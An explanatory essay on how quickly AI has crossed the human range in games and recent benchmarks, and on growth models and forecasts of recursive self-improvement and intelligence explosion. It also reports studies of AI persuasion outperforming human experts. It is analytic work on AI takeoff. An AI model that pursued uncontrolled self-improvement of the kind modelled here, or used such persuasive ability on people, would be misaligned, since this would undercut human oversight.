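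Draughts programs did eventually reach a limit, but it came from the game itself. In 2007 researchers proved that a draw is the best either side can force from the starting position, and worked out how to force it. A program that plays this way can improve only at setting traps for weaker opponents.

None of these programs stalled at human level, which is evidence against a barrier at that level for every kind of machine. It is weaker evidence that hardware limits explain why people stopped there. If people stopped because natural selection for intelligence was weak, we would also expect machines to pass human level, since programmers were trying to improve them.

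People wrote better programs and chip makers built faster computers; the programs didn't improve themselves, either. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, a forum post, estimates that faster hardware explains 30–50% of recent progress in computer chess and better programs explain the rest, based on running old and new versions of a leading chess program at different speeds. In Go, however, faster hardware did little until somebody found a method that could use it. Brains had no equivalent of faster hardware or better programs.

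### Why the human range can look wide or narrow

Yudkowsky has long argued that AI will cross the human range quickly because human brains are so alike. A mouse differs from a chimpanzee in neuron count and brain structure much more than an average person differs from Einstein.

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander found this argument convincing until he saw how slowly chess and Go programs had crossed the human range. In *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), he asked how the argument and this evidence could both be right, and considered four explanations.

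One explanation, from Grace, is that harmful mutations make people's abilities vary, however hard it is to improve the basic design. Alexander accepted this but thought it didn't solve the puzzle, because the gap between a mouse and an average person should still be far larger than the one between an average person and Einstein.

Another explanation is that people play chess with a brain that evolved for other things. Alexander compared this to a child who owns a powerful gaming computer but is only allowed to play Minecraft on it. If she needs a calculator, she has to build a very slow one out of Minecraft blocks. Bad chess players may be using their brains this inefficiently, while champions have found how to use more of their capacity. The explanation works less well for driving, which relies on vision and movement, both of which the brain did evolve for. Yet Alexander's impression in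 2017 was that self-driving cars had been stuck for a while between the worst human drivers and the best.

Perhaps "human level" is only an average of uneven skills, some far above the human range and others far below it. Alexander thought this was true but was surprised that the average fell within the human range so often.

Alexander found the data most consistent with people being enormously more intelligent than other animals, so that even modest variation among people spans a wide range of intelligence. He imagined a scale on which a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, the least intelligent person 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. An AI that started from 0 and gained 4 points a year would match a chimpanzee after 5 years and Einstein after 50, spending 37.5 of those years within the human range. He also worried that if evolution raised intelligence that much in so little time,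 greater intelligence may be easy to reach by adding more of the same, much as engineers can make a hydrogen bomb bigger by adding hydrogen.

Some evidence suggests that the range of human intelligence is wide. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* cites a 1957 finding that the best researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive ones, who were also the most numerous. In one Putnam mathematics competition, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. *How broad is the human cognitive spectrum*, a later forum discussion, explains why the width of the range matters in practice. It affects how much time passes between AI useful enough to change the economy and AI capable enough to be extremely dangerous.

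However, these comparisons mix inborn ability with training. A chess champion differs from a beginner mainly in having studied for years. To get from beginner to champion level, a program therefore has to match everything the champion has learned, as well as any advantage in the champion's brain. Yudkowsky's argument is about brains, so 49 years of chess programming doesn't refute it. AI Impacts likewise allows that general intelligence may behave differently from chess, because training may affect it less.

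The top of the human range can also rise. AI Impacts thinks Carlsen's record is probably higher than it would have been without chess programs, since players can learn from them, and Carlsen has called DeepMind's program AlphaZero his "hero". Professional Go players have also changed how they study and play since AlphaGo. Their brains are the same, so something other than hardware must have been limiting them, and the lack of a better teacher seems to have been part of it.

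### AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero

Early versions of AlphaGo first learned from thousands of human amateur and professional games, then improved by playing against themselves. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind (2017) presented in October 2017, used no human games. It started from random play and went on to win 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol.

It learned by repeating this process:

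1. A neural network looks at a position and estimates which moves are promising and who will win.
2. The program uses these estimates to explore many possible continuations. The move it chooses after this search is usually better than the network's first guess.
3. It plays both sides of a game in this way until the end, when the rules decide the winner.
4. Training adjusts the network so that its first guess is closer to the move the search chose, and its forecast is closer to the actual result.
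5. The improved network makes the next search stronger.

At every stage, the program can learn from its own searches, because its judgement is slightly better after a search than before one. The final score of each game keeps that judgement tied to what actually wins. The original AlphaGo used separate networks to choose moves and predict winners, and the World Economic Forum (2017) describes combining them into one as the breakthrough that made it possible to learn from scratch.

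In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) applied AlphaZero, a more general version of the Go method, to chess and the Japanese game shogi, again without training it on human games. The best chess programs at the time used rules for judging positions that human experts had refined over several decades.

Some people have told AI Impacts that AlphaZero was a discontinuity, at least in one system's ability to play several games. AI Impacts had not investigated this, but asked whether anybody had previously put much effort into that ability. If nobody had, a sudden improvement would be little evidence about tasks that many people already work on.

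### Running out of human examples

AlphaGo Zero suggests another reason why AI progress might slow down near human level. A system trained only to predict what people would do gets its best possible score by behaving exactly like a person, mistakes included. More computing power would help it imitate people more accurately, but once it did so perfectly, its training would not reward it for doing better than they do.

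This limit is not absolute. A system that learns from many experts can combine their knowledge and avoid mistakes that only a few of them make. In the retinopathy studies, the correct diagnosis was usually the pooled judgment of a group of experts. A program could do better than any single doctor by this standard, but no score could show that it was better than the group. If it detected a sign of disease that every expert had missed, the test would count this as an error.

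To go well beyond people, a system needs a way to tell which of two answers is better when no person knows. Games provide this because the rules determine who won, however good the moves were. Mathematics often does too. A computer can compare a numerical answer with the correct one, and proof-checking software such as Lean can verify each step of a proof that people would struggle to follow. Programmers can run code to see whether it works.

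The people who write the checks can make mistakes. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (June 2026) describes a corrected edition that fixed errors in 42% of the problems. A system trained against a wrong answer key would learn to give wrong answers.

Many important questions have no quick check, such as whether a company's ten-year plan is wise or a new theory of history is correct. Developers have to rely on human opinion or wait to see what happens, so progress on these questions could slow near human level even with unlimited chips. Such a slowdown might look like the human plateau but would have a different cause.

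### Results from 2025 and 2026

We expect progress past human level to be fastest on tasks with easy, reliable checks, such as mathematics. When Tier 4, the hardest part of the FrontierMath test, appeared in July 2025, the best AI score on its original 50 problems was about 5%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). Fourteen months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set of 43 problems. It then solved the one problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared that the test could no longer separate the best systems. The two scores are for different sets of problems, but correcting some answers can't explain such a large gain.

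*Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026) presents 722 manuscripts by an unreleased OpenAI model. Many include proofs in Lean. OpenAI warns that the results without such proofs may contain errors, so mathematicians will need time to judge them.

ARC-AGI-3 tests players on less familiar tasks by giving them small game-like puzzles to work out without instructions. People can solve all of them. When the test was released in March 2026, the best AI score was 0.5%. In July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16%.

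*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, September 2026) reports two scores for the model, because the foundation tested it with two harnesses. A harness is the software that shows the model each puzzle, carries out its moves and manages its record of what has happened. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's own features for managing long records. The foundation treats the lower score as the fair comparison between models. By that score Astra was still well behind people, and by the higher one it had caught up. Whether to count such tools as part of ability is also unclear for office workers, though not for chess players, since a person with a notebook can do things they can't do from memory.

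METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, uses a scale with no fixed maximum score. It records how long skilled people take to complete tasks, mainly in software, and then estimates the length of task that an AI completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. That is about six doublings in 29 months. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%, or about a third of a doubling.

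METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model it tested in March 2026, at 16 hours or more. It warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its present tasks, so we can't tell from these measurements whether progress has since sped up or slowed down. A time horizon of 16 hours also does not mean human level, because people can complete projects that take months, and they succeed at routine tasks much more than half the time.

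AI has also passed human experts at persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues, in the preprint *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The researchers didn't need to be more persuasive than the AI to measure this, because they only had to see how people responded.

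AI took decades to cross the human range in board games, but went from almost nothing to human level or beyond on FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-3 in little more than a year. The comparison is not quite fair, because a beginner can play chess but most people would score zero on FrontierMath's Tier 4, which covers only the upper end of the human range. Still, anyone who expects AI to need decades on each new task because it did in chess has to explain why it progressed so much faster on these.

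### How the scale affects the result

Whether progress looks steady or sudden depends partly on what we measure. Suppose a chess program gains 47 Elo points every year, about the actual rate since 2006, and plays the same human champion each year. A draw counts as half a point for each side.

| Years before or after it equals the champion | Difference in Elo | Program's points for each point the champion scores | Program's share of the points |
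|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years before | −470 | 0.07 | 6% |
| 5 years before | −235 | 0.26 | 21% |
| Equal | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 5 years after | +235 | 3.9 | 79% |
| 10 years after | +470 | 15 | 94% |

By Elo rating, the program improves by the same amount every year. The ratio in the third column grows exponentially, by about 31% a year. The share of points rises fastest when the program is at human level, then levels off because it can't go above 100%. Someone looking only at the last column might conclude that progress had surged near human level and then stalled, although the program had kept improving at the same rate.

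The photograph test shows the same problem with real data. The best error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 15.3% in 2012 and 4.5% in 2015. Progress slowed from about 6.5 percentage points a year to 3.6, but the share of remaining errors eliminated each year rose from about 26% to 33%, which looks like faster progress. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* notes that the percentage of wrong answers is unlikely to change linearly over time. Anyone who claims that AI is speeding up or slowing down therefore needs to specify the scale, and preferably explain why a step on that scale matters.

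METR's scale has an advantage here because hours of work mean something outside the test. Live Science's *AI can handle tasks twice as complex every few months* reports that the researchers behind the scale wanted to measure absolute performance, not just how systems compare with each other. But the growth is exponential only when measured in hours. Like economic growth, it looks linear to anyone who values each doubling equally.

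A test cannot measure ability beyond its hardest task. A system that gets everything right on FrontierMath could be slightly better than the test requires or vastly better. AlphaGo Zero's 100–0 win similarly doesn't show how much stronger it was than its opponent. Winning 99 games out of 100 would have meant a lead of about 800 Elo points, but the Elo formula gives an infinite lead for a perfect score. Researchers can keep measuring progress in chess only because programs can play other programs.

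### Where people are still ahead

A machine can surpass people at one task and be useless at others. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* gives the example of Deep Blue, which could not apply its skill at chess to any unrelated problem. The records for chess, Go and draughts are therefore evidence about particular skills, and don't show what would happen if a machine reached human level at nearly everything. The 2026 results are closer to that case because a single model can take tests of both mathematics and unfamiliar puzzles, but these tests still have clear goals.

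Real jobs are harder to test. OpenAI worked with hundreds of experts to create GDPval, a set of realistic tasks from many occupations. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* reports that GPT-5.2, an earlier OpenAI model, matched industry experts on it, yet AI's effects on the economy remained small. One likely reason is that a test gives the AI a complete description of each task, while a worker has to find out what needs doing, ask colleagues for missing information and deal with the consequences of mistakes.

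A medical AI program can match experts on the images its developers chose and do much worse on patients from an ordinary clinic. Google's program for detecting diabetic retinopathy matched specialists in 2016. A later comparison tested seven retinopathy programs on 311,604 images from 23,724 American veterans. According to Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy*, the programs caught between 51% and 86% of cases, and most did no better than human graders.

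People also keep learning as they work. The OECD rates AI's language ability on a five-level scale and reserves the top level for systems that learn continuously, without separate rounds of training. Today's leading models still gain most of their abilities in such rounds. A new employee can usually avoid repeating a mistake the next day, but a model may repeat it until its developers train a new version or someone adds the correction to its instructions.

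## Growth models and expert forecasts for the period after human-level AI

People still direct most AI research. If AI systems took over that work, each improvement could help produce the next, and progress could become much faster. Economists and philosophers have built simple mathematical models of this feedback to find out when it would speed up progress and when it would die away.

### The standard equation

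Most of these models contain some version of one equation:

*dA/dt = kA^r*

Here *A* is an AI's capability, or how efficiently it uses computing power, and *dA/dt* is how fast *A* is rising. The constant *k* sets the speed, and the exponent *r* describes whether each gain makes the next one easier. If *r* is 1, every doubling of *A* takes the same time, which is exponential growth. Each doubling takes longer than the last if *r* is below 1, and less time if it is above 1.

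Suppose the first doubling takes a year.

| Value of *r* | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 years | 23 years | about 75 years |
| 1 | 1 year | 1 year | 10 years |
| 1.5 | 8.5 months | 16 days | 3.3 years |

Ten doublings multiply *A* by about 1,000. When *r* is 1.5, the eleventh doubling takes 11 days and the twelfth takes 8. Infinitely many doublings fit into about 3.4 years, so the graph of *A* rises towards a vertical line (a vertical asymptote).

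The philosopher Toby Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field literally expects intelligence to become infinite. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) says that people who use equations with this result expect them to fit for a while and then fail. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, mentions a famous model from 1960 that has now failed in this way. It predicted that world population would become infinite by 2026, but the population is a little over 8 billion.

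Over short periods, whether *r* is slightly above or below 1 matters less than it may seem. Ten doublings take about 14 years if *r* is 0.9 and 7.5 years if it is 1.1. The difference becomes enormous only if growth continues for much longer.

### What determines *r*

The economist Charles Jones proposed a model of research in 1995 that many writers now apply to AI:

*dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)*

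*L* is the number of researchers and *δ* is how productive each one is. The other two letters describe familiar problems in research:

- **λ is the return to adding researchers.** It is at most 1, because people who work at the same time duplicate each other's efforts. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast.
- **β is how fast ideas get harder to find.** If β is 0.5 and the number of researchers stays the same, the percentage growth rate halves each time *A* quadruples.

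With a fixed number of human researchers, any β above 0 makes growth slower than exponential. Ord shows how this changes if AI does all the research:

1. The amount of research labour is now the available compute, *C*, multiplied by how efficiently AI uses it, so *L = CA*.
2. Putting this into Jones's equation gives *dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^λ × A^(1 − β)*.
3. If the compute stays the same, *δ × C^λ* is a constant. Adding the two exponents of *A* gives *r = 1 + λ − β*.

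Growth therefore accelerates if λ is greater than β. For example, *r* is 1.2 if λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, but only 0.8 if λ is 0.4 and β is 0.6.

Tom Davidson and his co-authors, including those at Forethought, use *r* for a different quantity, λ divided by β. This is roughly the number of times efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. It also crosses 1 when λ equals β, but its other values differ. For example, when λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, Davidson's *r* is 1.5 rather than 1.2.

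Ord points out that the model describes an explosion in labour, not intelligence. As *A* rises, the same computers can run more AI researchers, but the researchers don't have to be more intelligent. He treats the result as a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making themselves more intelligent.

### How long each round takes

The equation treats improvement as continuous, but developers improve AI in rounds. They change a design, train a new system and test it before they can use it to help with the next one. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time, and proves that *A* can reach a vertical asymptote only if two conditions hold:

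- **The rounds get shorter fast enough.** If they take 1 year, then 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, infinitely many rounds fit into two years. If they take 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total has no limit. A hundred rounds take 5.2 years and a thousand take 7.5.
- **The gains add up without limit.** They don't have to get larger. Adding the same amount to *A* in every round is enough.

If every round takes at least some minimum time, *A* has no vertical asymptote, however much each round adds. Growth could still be faster than exponential, for instance if *A* doubled in the first round, quadrupled in the second and grew sixteenfold in the third.

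Ord thinks there is very likely a minimum time for each round of AI improvement. Developers can improve the software around a model in seconds, but this software contributes only a tiny part of AI progress, and the gains would probably soon run out if nothing else changed. Improving the main stage of training takes months. Designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades.

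Suppose that each round doubles *A* and has a minimum length of three months. With *r* at 1.5, the first five doublings still take 2.8 years, and the fifth takes exactly three months. The next five take three months each, so all ten take about 4.1 years instead of 3.3. The minimum adds only nine months to a thousandfold improvement, but *A* then keeps growing sixteenfold a year instead of heading towards infinity in a finite time.

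Ord finds it plausible that progress would start at the pace of human research, speed up as AI shortens each round of research, and settle into a much faster exponential. It would eventually level off, perhaps because of limits in the hardware, the data or the basic design. He adds that even a plain speed-up could be dangerous. If AI research went ten times as fast, society would have to deal with a decade of progress every year.

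We can apply the same two quantities to people, although this is an inference and not Ord's argument. A human generation takes decades, and parents can't redesign their children's brains. Slow generations alone would not have caused the plateau, because even tiny gains would have added up over 11,000 generations. So the gain per generation must have been close to zero, which suggests that weak selection or the inability to edit brains explains the plateau better than slow reproduction does.

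### Estimates of the feedback

Forethought studied how much past research effort improved AI algorithms. It concluded that once AI can automate all AI research, the feedback from AI improving AI could overcome diminishing returns even without more chips.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and seven other economists (2026) try to measure whether AI progress has already entered what they call a self-sustaining acceleration. They ask when progress would keep speeding up even if the number of human researchers and the amount of compute stopped growing. Automating all research would not guarantee this, because progress could still slow if the difficulty of finding new ideas rose quickly enough.

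They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many test results into one score. Their calculation has three parts:

1. Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so, by their estimate, has the research effort behind it. Efficiency has therefore risen in proportion to effort.
2. Past results suggest that a rise of roughly 15% in efficiency adds about one ECI point.
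3. The feedback is then strong enough to sustain itself if one more ECI point increases research effort by at least 15%.

We have almost no direct evidence about how much an ECI point increases research effort, so Cunningham and colleagues make a rough comparison. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet appeared in February 2025, AI's benefit to programmers was not clearly above zero. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff have since reported that Claude Mythos Preview makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which is below the 15% threshold. Staff would have had to report a roughly tenfold gain to reach it.

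Even 9% is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. Staff are also only one input to research, and the paper cites an estimate that researchers' pay is about a third of the cost of developing a model. If each input is weighted by its share of the cost, making staff four times as productive increases total research effort by only about 60%, or 3% per point.

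An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. If the first eight points gave no benefit and the last eight gave the full fourfold gain, each of the last eight added about 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues do think the benefit per point is rising.

The threshold depends on how fast algorithms have improved, and published estimates of this rate differ widely. The table varies only this rate and keeps the other assumptions the same.

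| Yearly improvement in algorithmic efficiency | Extra research effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|
| 2.5 times | about 18% |
| 3 times | about 15% |
| 10 times | about 7% |

With the highest estimate, a 9% gain per point would already be enough for a self-sustaining acceleration, but with the adjustment for researchers' share of costs, the gain falls short in every row. Two of the paper's authors, writing for METR (2026), call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The calculation seems more useful for showing which numbers we need than where AI is now.

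AI research could also accelerate without much effect on the rest of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, such as making a training program run faster, from the broad abilities that most jobs require. AI needs only the narrow ones to speed up AI research. They cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

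### Whether compute would stop a software explosion

Even if the returns to research are high enough, hardware could still be the limit. Training an AI from scratch takes months, and testing new algorithms often takes a lot of compute. Forethought examined both obstacles and found possible ways around them. Better algorithms have reduced the compute needed for experiments and training runs in the past, so AI researchers might keep making them faster. Ord replies that this can't continue indefinitely, because training time will reach some minimum.

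Most of the compute in AI research goes to testing new ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research compute in 2024 on experiments and 10% on the final training of its models. If each test needs a fixed amount of compute, a company that already uses all its computers can't test more ideas by hiring a thousand times as many researchers. The new researchers help only if they choose better ideas or find ways to test them with less compute.

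Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, who are also among the nine authors, tried in 2025 to measure how well AI companies can replace compute with researchers. They looked at what companies did when the relative prices of the two changed, but their results were inconclusive. An experiment that gave research teams random amounts of staff and compute would be more informative but very expensive. As a cheaper alternative, Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

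Some algorithms may also be useful only on large computers. Work by Hans Gundlach and others suggests that algorithmic progress has helped large training runs much more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme formula, in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of algorithmic efficiency and compute. If compute stays at 100 units, raising efficiency from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing unless compute also increases.

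This pattern may partly reflect what developers were looking for. They expected to have more compute each year, so they had little reason to search for algorithms that work best with a fixed amount. AI researchers who could not get more chips would have a strong reason to search for such algorithms. Past progress therefore can't show how much they would find.

A company can also use the money its AI earns to buy more chips. This would ease the shortage, but Cunningham and colleagues expect this feedback to be slower because investors and factories respond much more slowly than software.

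Bottlenecks can also arise within the software. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and that AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI made that process free, training would still cost half as much as before. Progress would speed up for a while and then stall until AI learned to improve the other process. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt and think AI's uneven abilities are likely to cause some growth spurts. During a spurt, it would be hard to tell from the rate of progress alone whether a lasting acceleration had begun.

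### Reasons to doubt sustained growth

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, accepts for the sake of argument that AI might approach human intelligence. He doubts that its intelligence would then grow fast enough for long enough to vastly exceed that of people. Even exponential growth may not look like an explosion. At 2% a year, a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years. By contrast, in a model from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

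Thorstad thinks such a strong claim needs strong evidence, and that research usually gets harder as it progresses. After adjusting for inflation, US regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the fish that remain are the hardest to catch. On this view, better researchers would not solve the problem, because the remaining discoveries are themselves harder to make.

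He also cites computer chips, whose makers needed 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971 to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years. But over those 43 years the number of transistors doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled only about four times, which is about five doublings of transistors for each doubling of effort. Davidson's ratio only has to be greater than 1, so these figures don't show that feedback would fail. If chips had been able to do the research on their own successors, and nothing else had held them back, progress would have accelerated.

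In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a case in which computers do all the research on faster computers, so each doubling of their speed halves the time until the next doubling. His example leaves out the rising difficulty of research and the time it takes to build a chip factory. Thorstad's argument is therefore stronger on bottlenecks, where one slow step holds back the whole process, than on ideas getting harder to find.

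Thorstad's objection to David Chalmers is also hard to answer. Chalmers supported his proportionality thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He argued that a fairly small difference in ability separated designing a computer from designing nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available, so it can't show that returns would stay high through many rounds of self-improvement. Ord reaches a similar conclusion from the mathematics. Measurements over a limited range can't confirm or rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve.

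Intelligence may also grow more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors on the best chips grew by a factor of about 33 million between 1972 and 2022, but Thorstad doubts that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. He cites a study of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling, in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear improvement.

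The computer scientist Ed Felten had made the same argument about chess on the blog of CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton University. He asked what would happen if designing machines were like chess, so that the rate of improvement depended only on the logarithm of intelligence:

*dA/dt = k × log A*

In Felten's model, intelligence after a long time *T* would be roughly proportional to *T × log T*, which grows barely faster than a straight line. If growth were exactly linear and the first doubling took a year, ten doublings would take 1,023 years. They would take less time in Felten's model, but there would be no explosion. He thought diminishing returns of this kind were very plausible for machine design, though he said we can't know for sure.

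Ord points out that progress in chess looks like a straight line in Elo points but exponential in the odds of winning. This weakens the evidence from chess, but it doesn't show that Felten is wrong about machine design. Neither scale measures how much better an AI becomes at designing the next AI. Cunningham and colleagues try to capture this with the effect of an ECI point on research, which is the number they know least about.

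AI Impacts argues more generally that positive feedback loops are common but very rarely become fast and lasting enough to dominate what happens in the world. Anyone who expects this of AI therefore needs a reason beyond the existence of a loop. AI Impacts says one such reason would be a quantitative model that points to very fast growth. Cunningham and colleagues have tried to model the loop quantitatively, but with their central estimates it is too weak to produce such growth.

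### What AI companies report

*When AI builds itself* describes how work at Anthropic has changed. Until 2023 the company's staff wrote code much as people do at any technology company. They then began to copy short pieces of code from chatbots, and from 2025 they used agents that could write and edit whole files.

Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's account that the amount of code each engineer added per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. They also cite Anthropic's comparison of Claude with its human researchers on choosing the next step in a research project. Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for models released in 2025.

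Lines of code are a poor measure of progress, since a long program may be no better than a short one. Choosing the next step well is closer to what researchers do, but 64% is a modest lead, and the company that made the comparison had a product to sell.

Workers' own estimates of how much AI helps them vary a lot. Technical workers in a METR survey said it made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, well below the fourfold gain Anthropic's staff reported. Such estimates can be badly wrong. A study from early 2025 found that AI made experienced programmers less productive.

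Spending is another measure of how much AI companies use their own systems. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) discussed on his blog a chart of what OpenAI's researchers spend on coding agents. He wrote that the median researcher spent almost nothing in February 2026, about $150 a day in June and roughly $600 a day by late August, a rate that comes to about $150,000 over 250 working days. He guesses that the jump came when staff got access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also reported in July that the share of its research compute going to coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months.

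These figures show that OpenAI expects the agents to be worth paying for, but they measure the inputs to research, not its results. If spending on agents rises faster than progress, the return to research is falling. Cunningham and colleagues had to leave this spending out of their calculation because no company has published what share of its research budget goes to agents.

Results are easier to measure in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder reports that contestants had made training 33 times as fast through 82 improvements. METR estimated that each further 1% speedup took about 16 hours of human work, mostly on ideas that failed. At that rate, the 33-fold gain would have taken about 5,600 hours, or roughly three years of one person's work, though METR says its estimate is very uncertain. AI agents had made only small contributions.

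AI agents may be finding mainly the improvements that people could easily have found. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent to a robot that helps to pick apples. If the robot can reach only the lower branches, it may fill many baskets on the first day and very few on the second. A large early gain from AI agents is therefore weak evidence that they will keep speeding up research. A better model could reach higher branches, so later gains depend largely on how much further each new model can reach.

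Results from tests in the companies' own safety reports are also mixed. AI systems generally do better than people at making a program run faster, even when the people have 8 to 40 hours to work on it, but they still fail most of the time at finding the causes of complicated faults. A program's speed is easy to measure, so these results fit the pattern in other fields, where AI has improved fastest on tasks with a clear score.

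### Forecasts

Two surveys that Thorstad cites, both published around 2016, asked AI researchers when human-level AI would arrive. In the first, the median respondent gave a 50% chance within 40 years and a 90% chance within 100, though the results changed somewhat with the wording of the question. In the second, which surveyed highly cited researchers, the median answers were a 50% chance by 2050 and a 90% chance by 2070. These answers are ten years old, and they don't show how soon after human-level AI the respondents expected superintelligence.

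In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it lasted minutes, hours or days, and moderate if it lasted months or years. He argued that a takeoff was highly likely to be one or the other. Ord's generation time, the length of each round of improvement, helps show how different they are. Suppose that superintelligence means being a thousand times as capable as a person, or about ten doublings, and that each round doubles capability. The takeoff then lasts two and a half years if each round takes three months, and ten days if each takes a day. Training a leading model takes months, so a takeoff that fast would need a way to improve AI without repeating that training.

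METR ran a small forecasting study in August 2025 on how much AI might speed up its own development. Participants forecast the growth of effective compute, which combines the amount of compute with the efficiency of algorithms. The median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median superforecaster, someone with a record of unusually accurate predictions, gave 8%. At that pace, a year's progress would take four months, which is a large change but much less than most people mean by an intelligence explosion. Both groups answered before most of the 2026 evidence appeared.

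In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 there would be an AI "powerful enough that it could autonomously build its own successor". His forecast is compatible with the lower numbers from METR's study. An AI could build its successor without help and still take as long as people do, if both had to wait for the same computers. Clark knows more than most forecasters about what AI companies are doing, but he has a financial interest in their success.

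Politics could slow AI down even if it became able to improve itself quickly. Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Such opposition would slow AI researchers directly if they turn out to need much more compute for their experiments, but it would matter much less if they can make most of their progress on existing chips.
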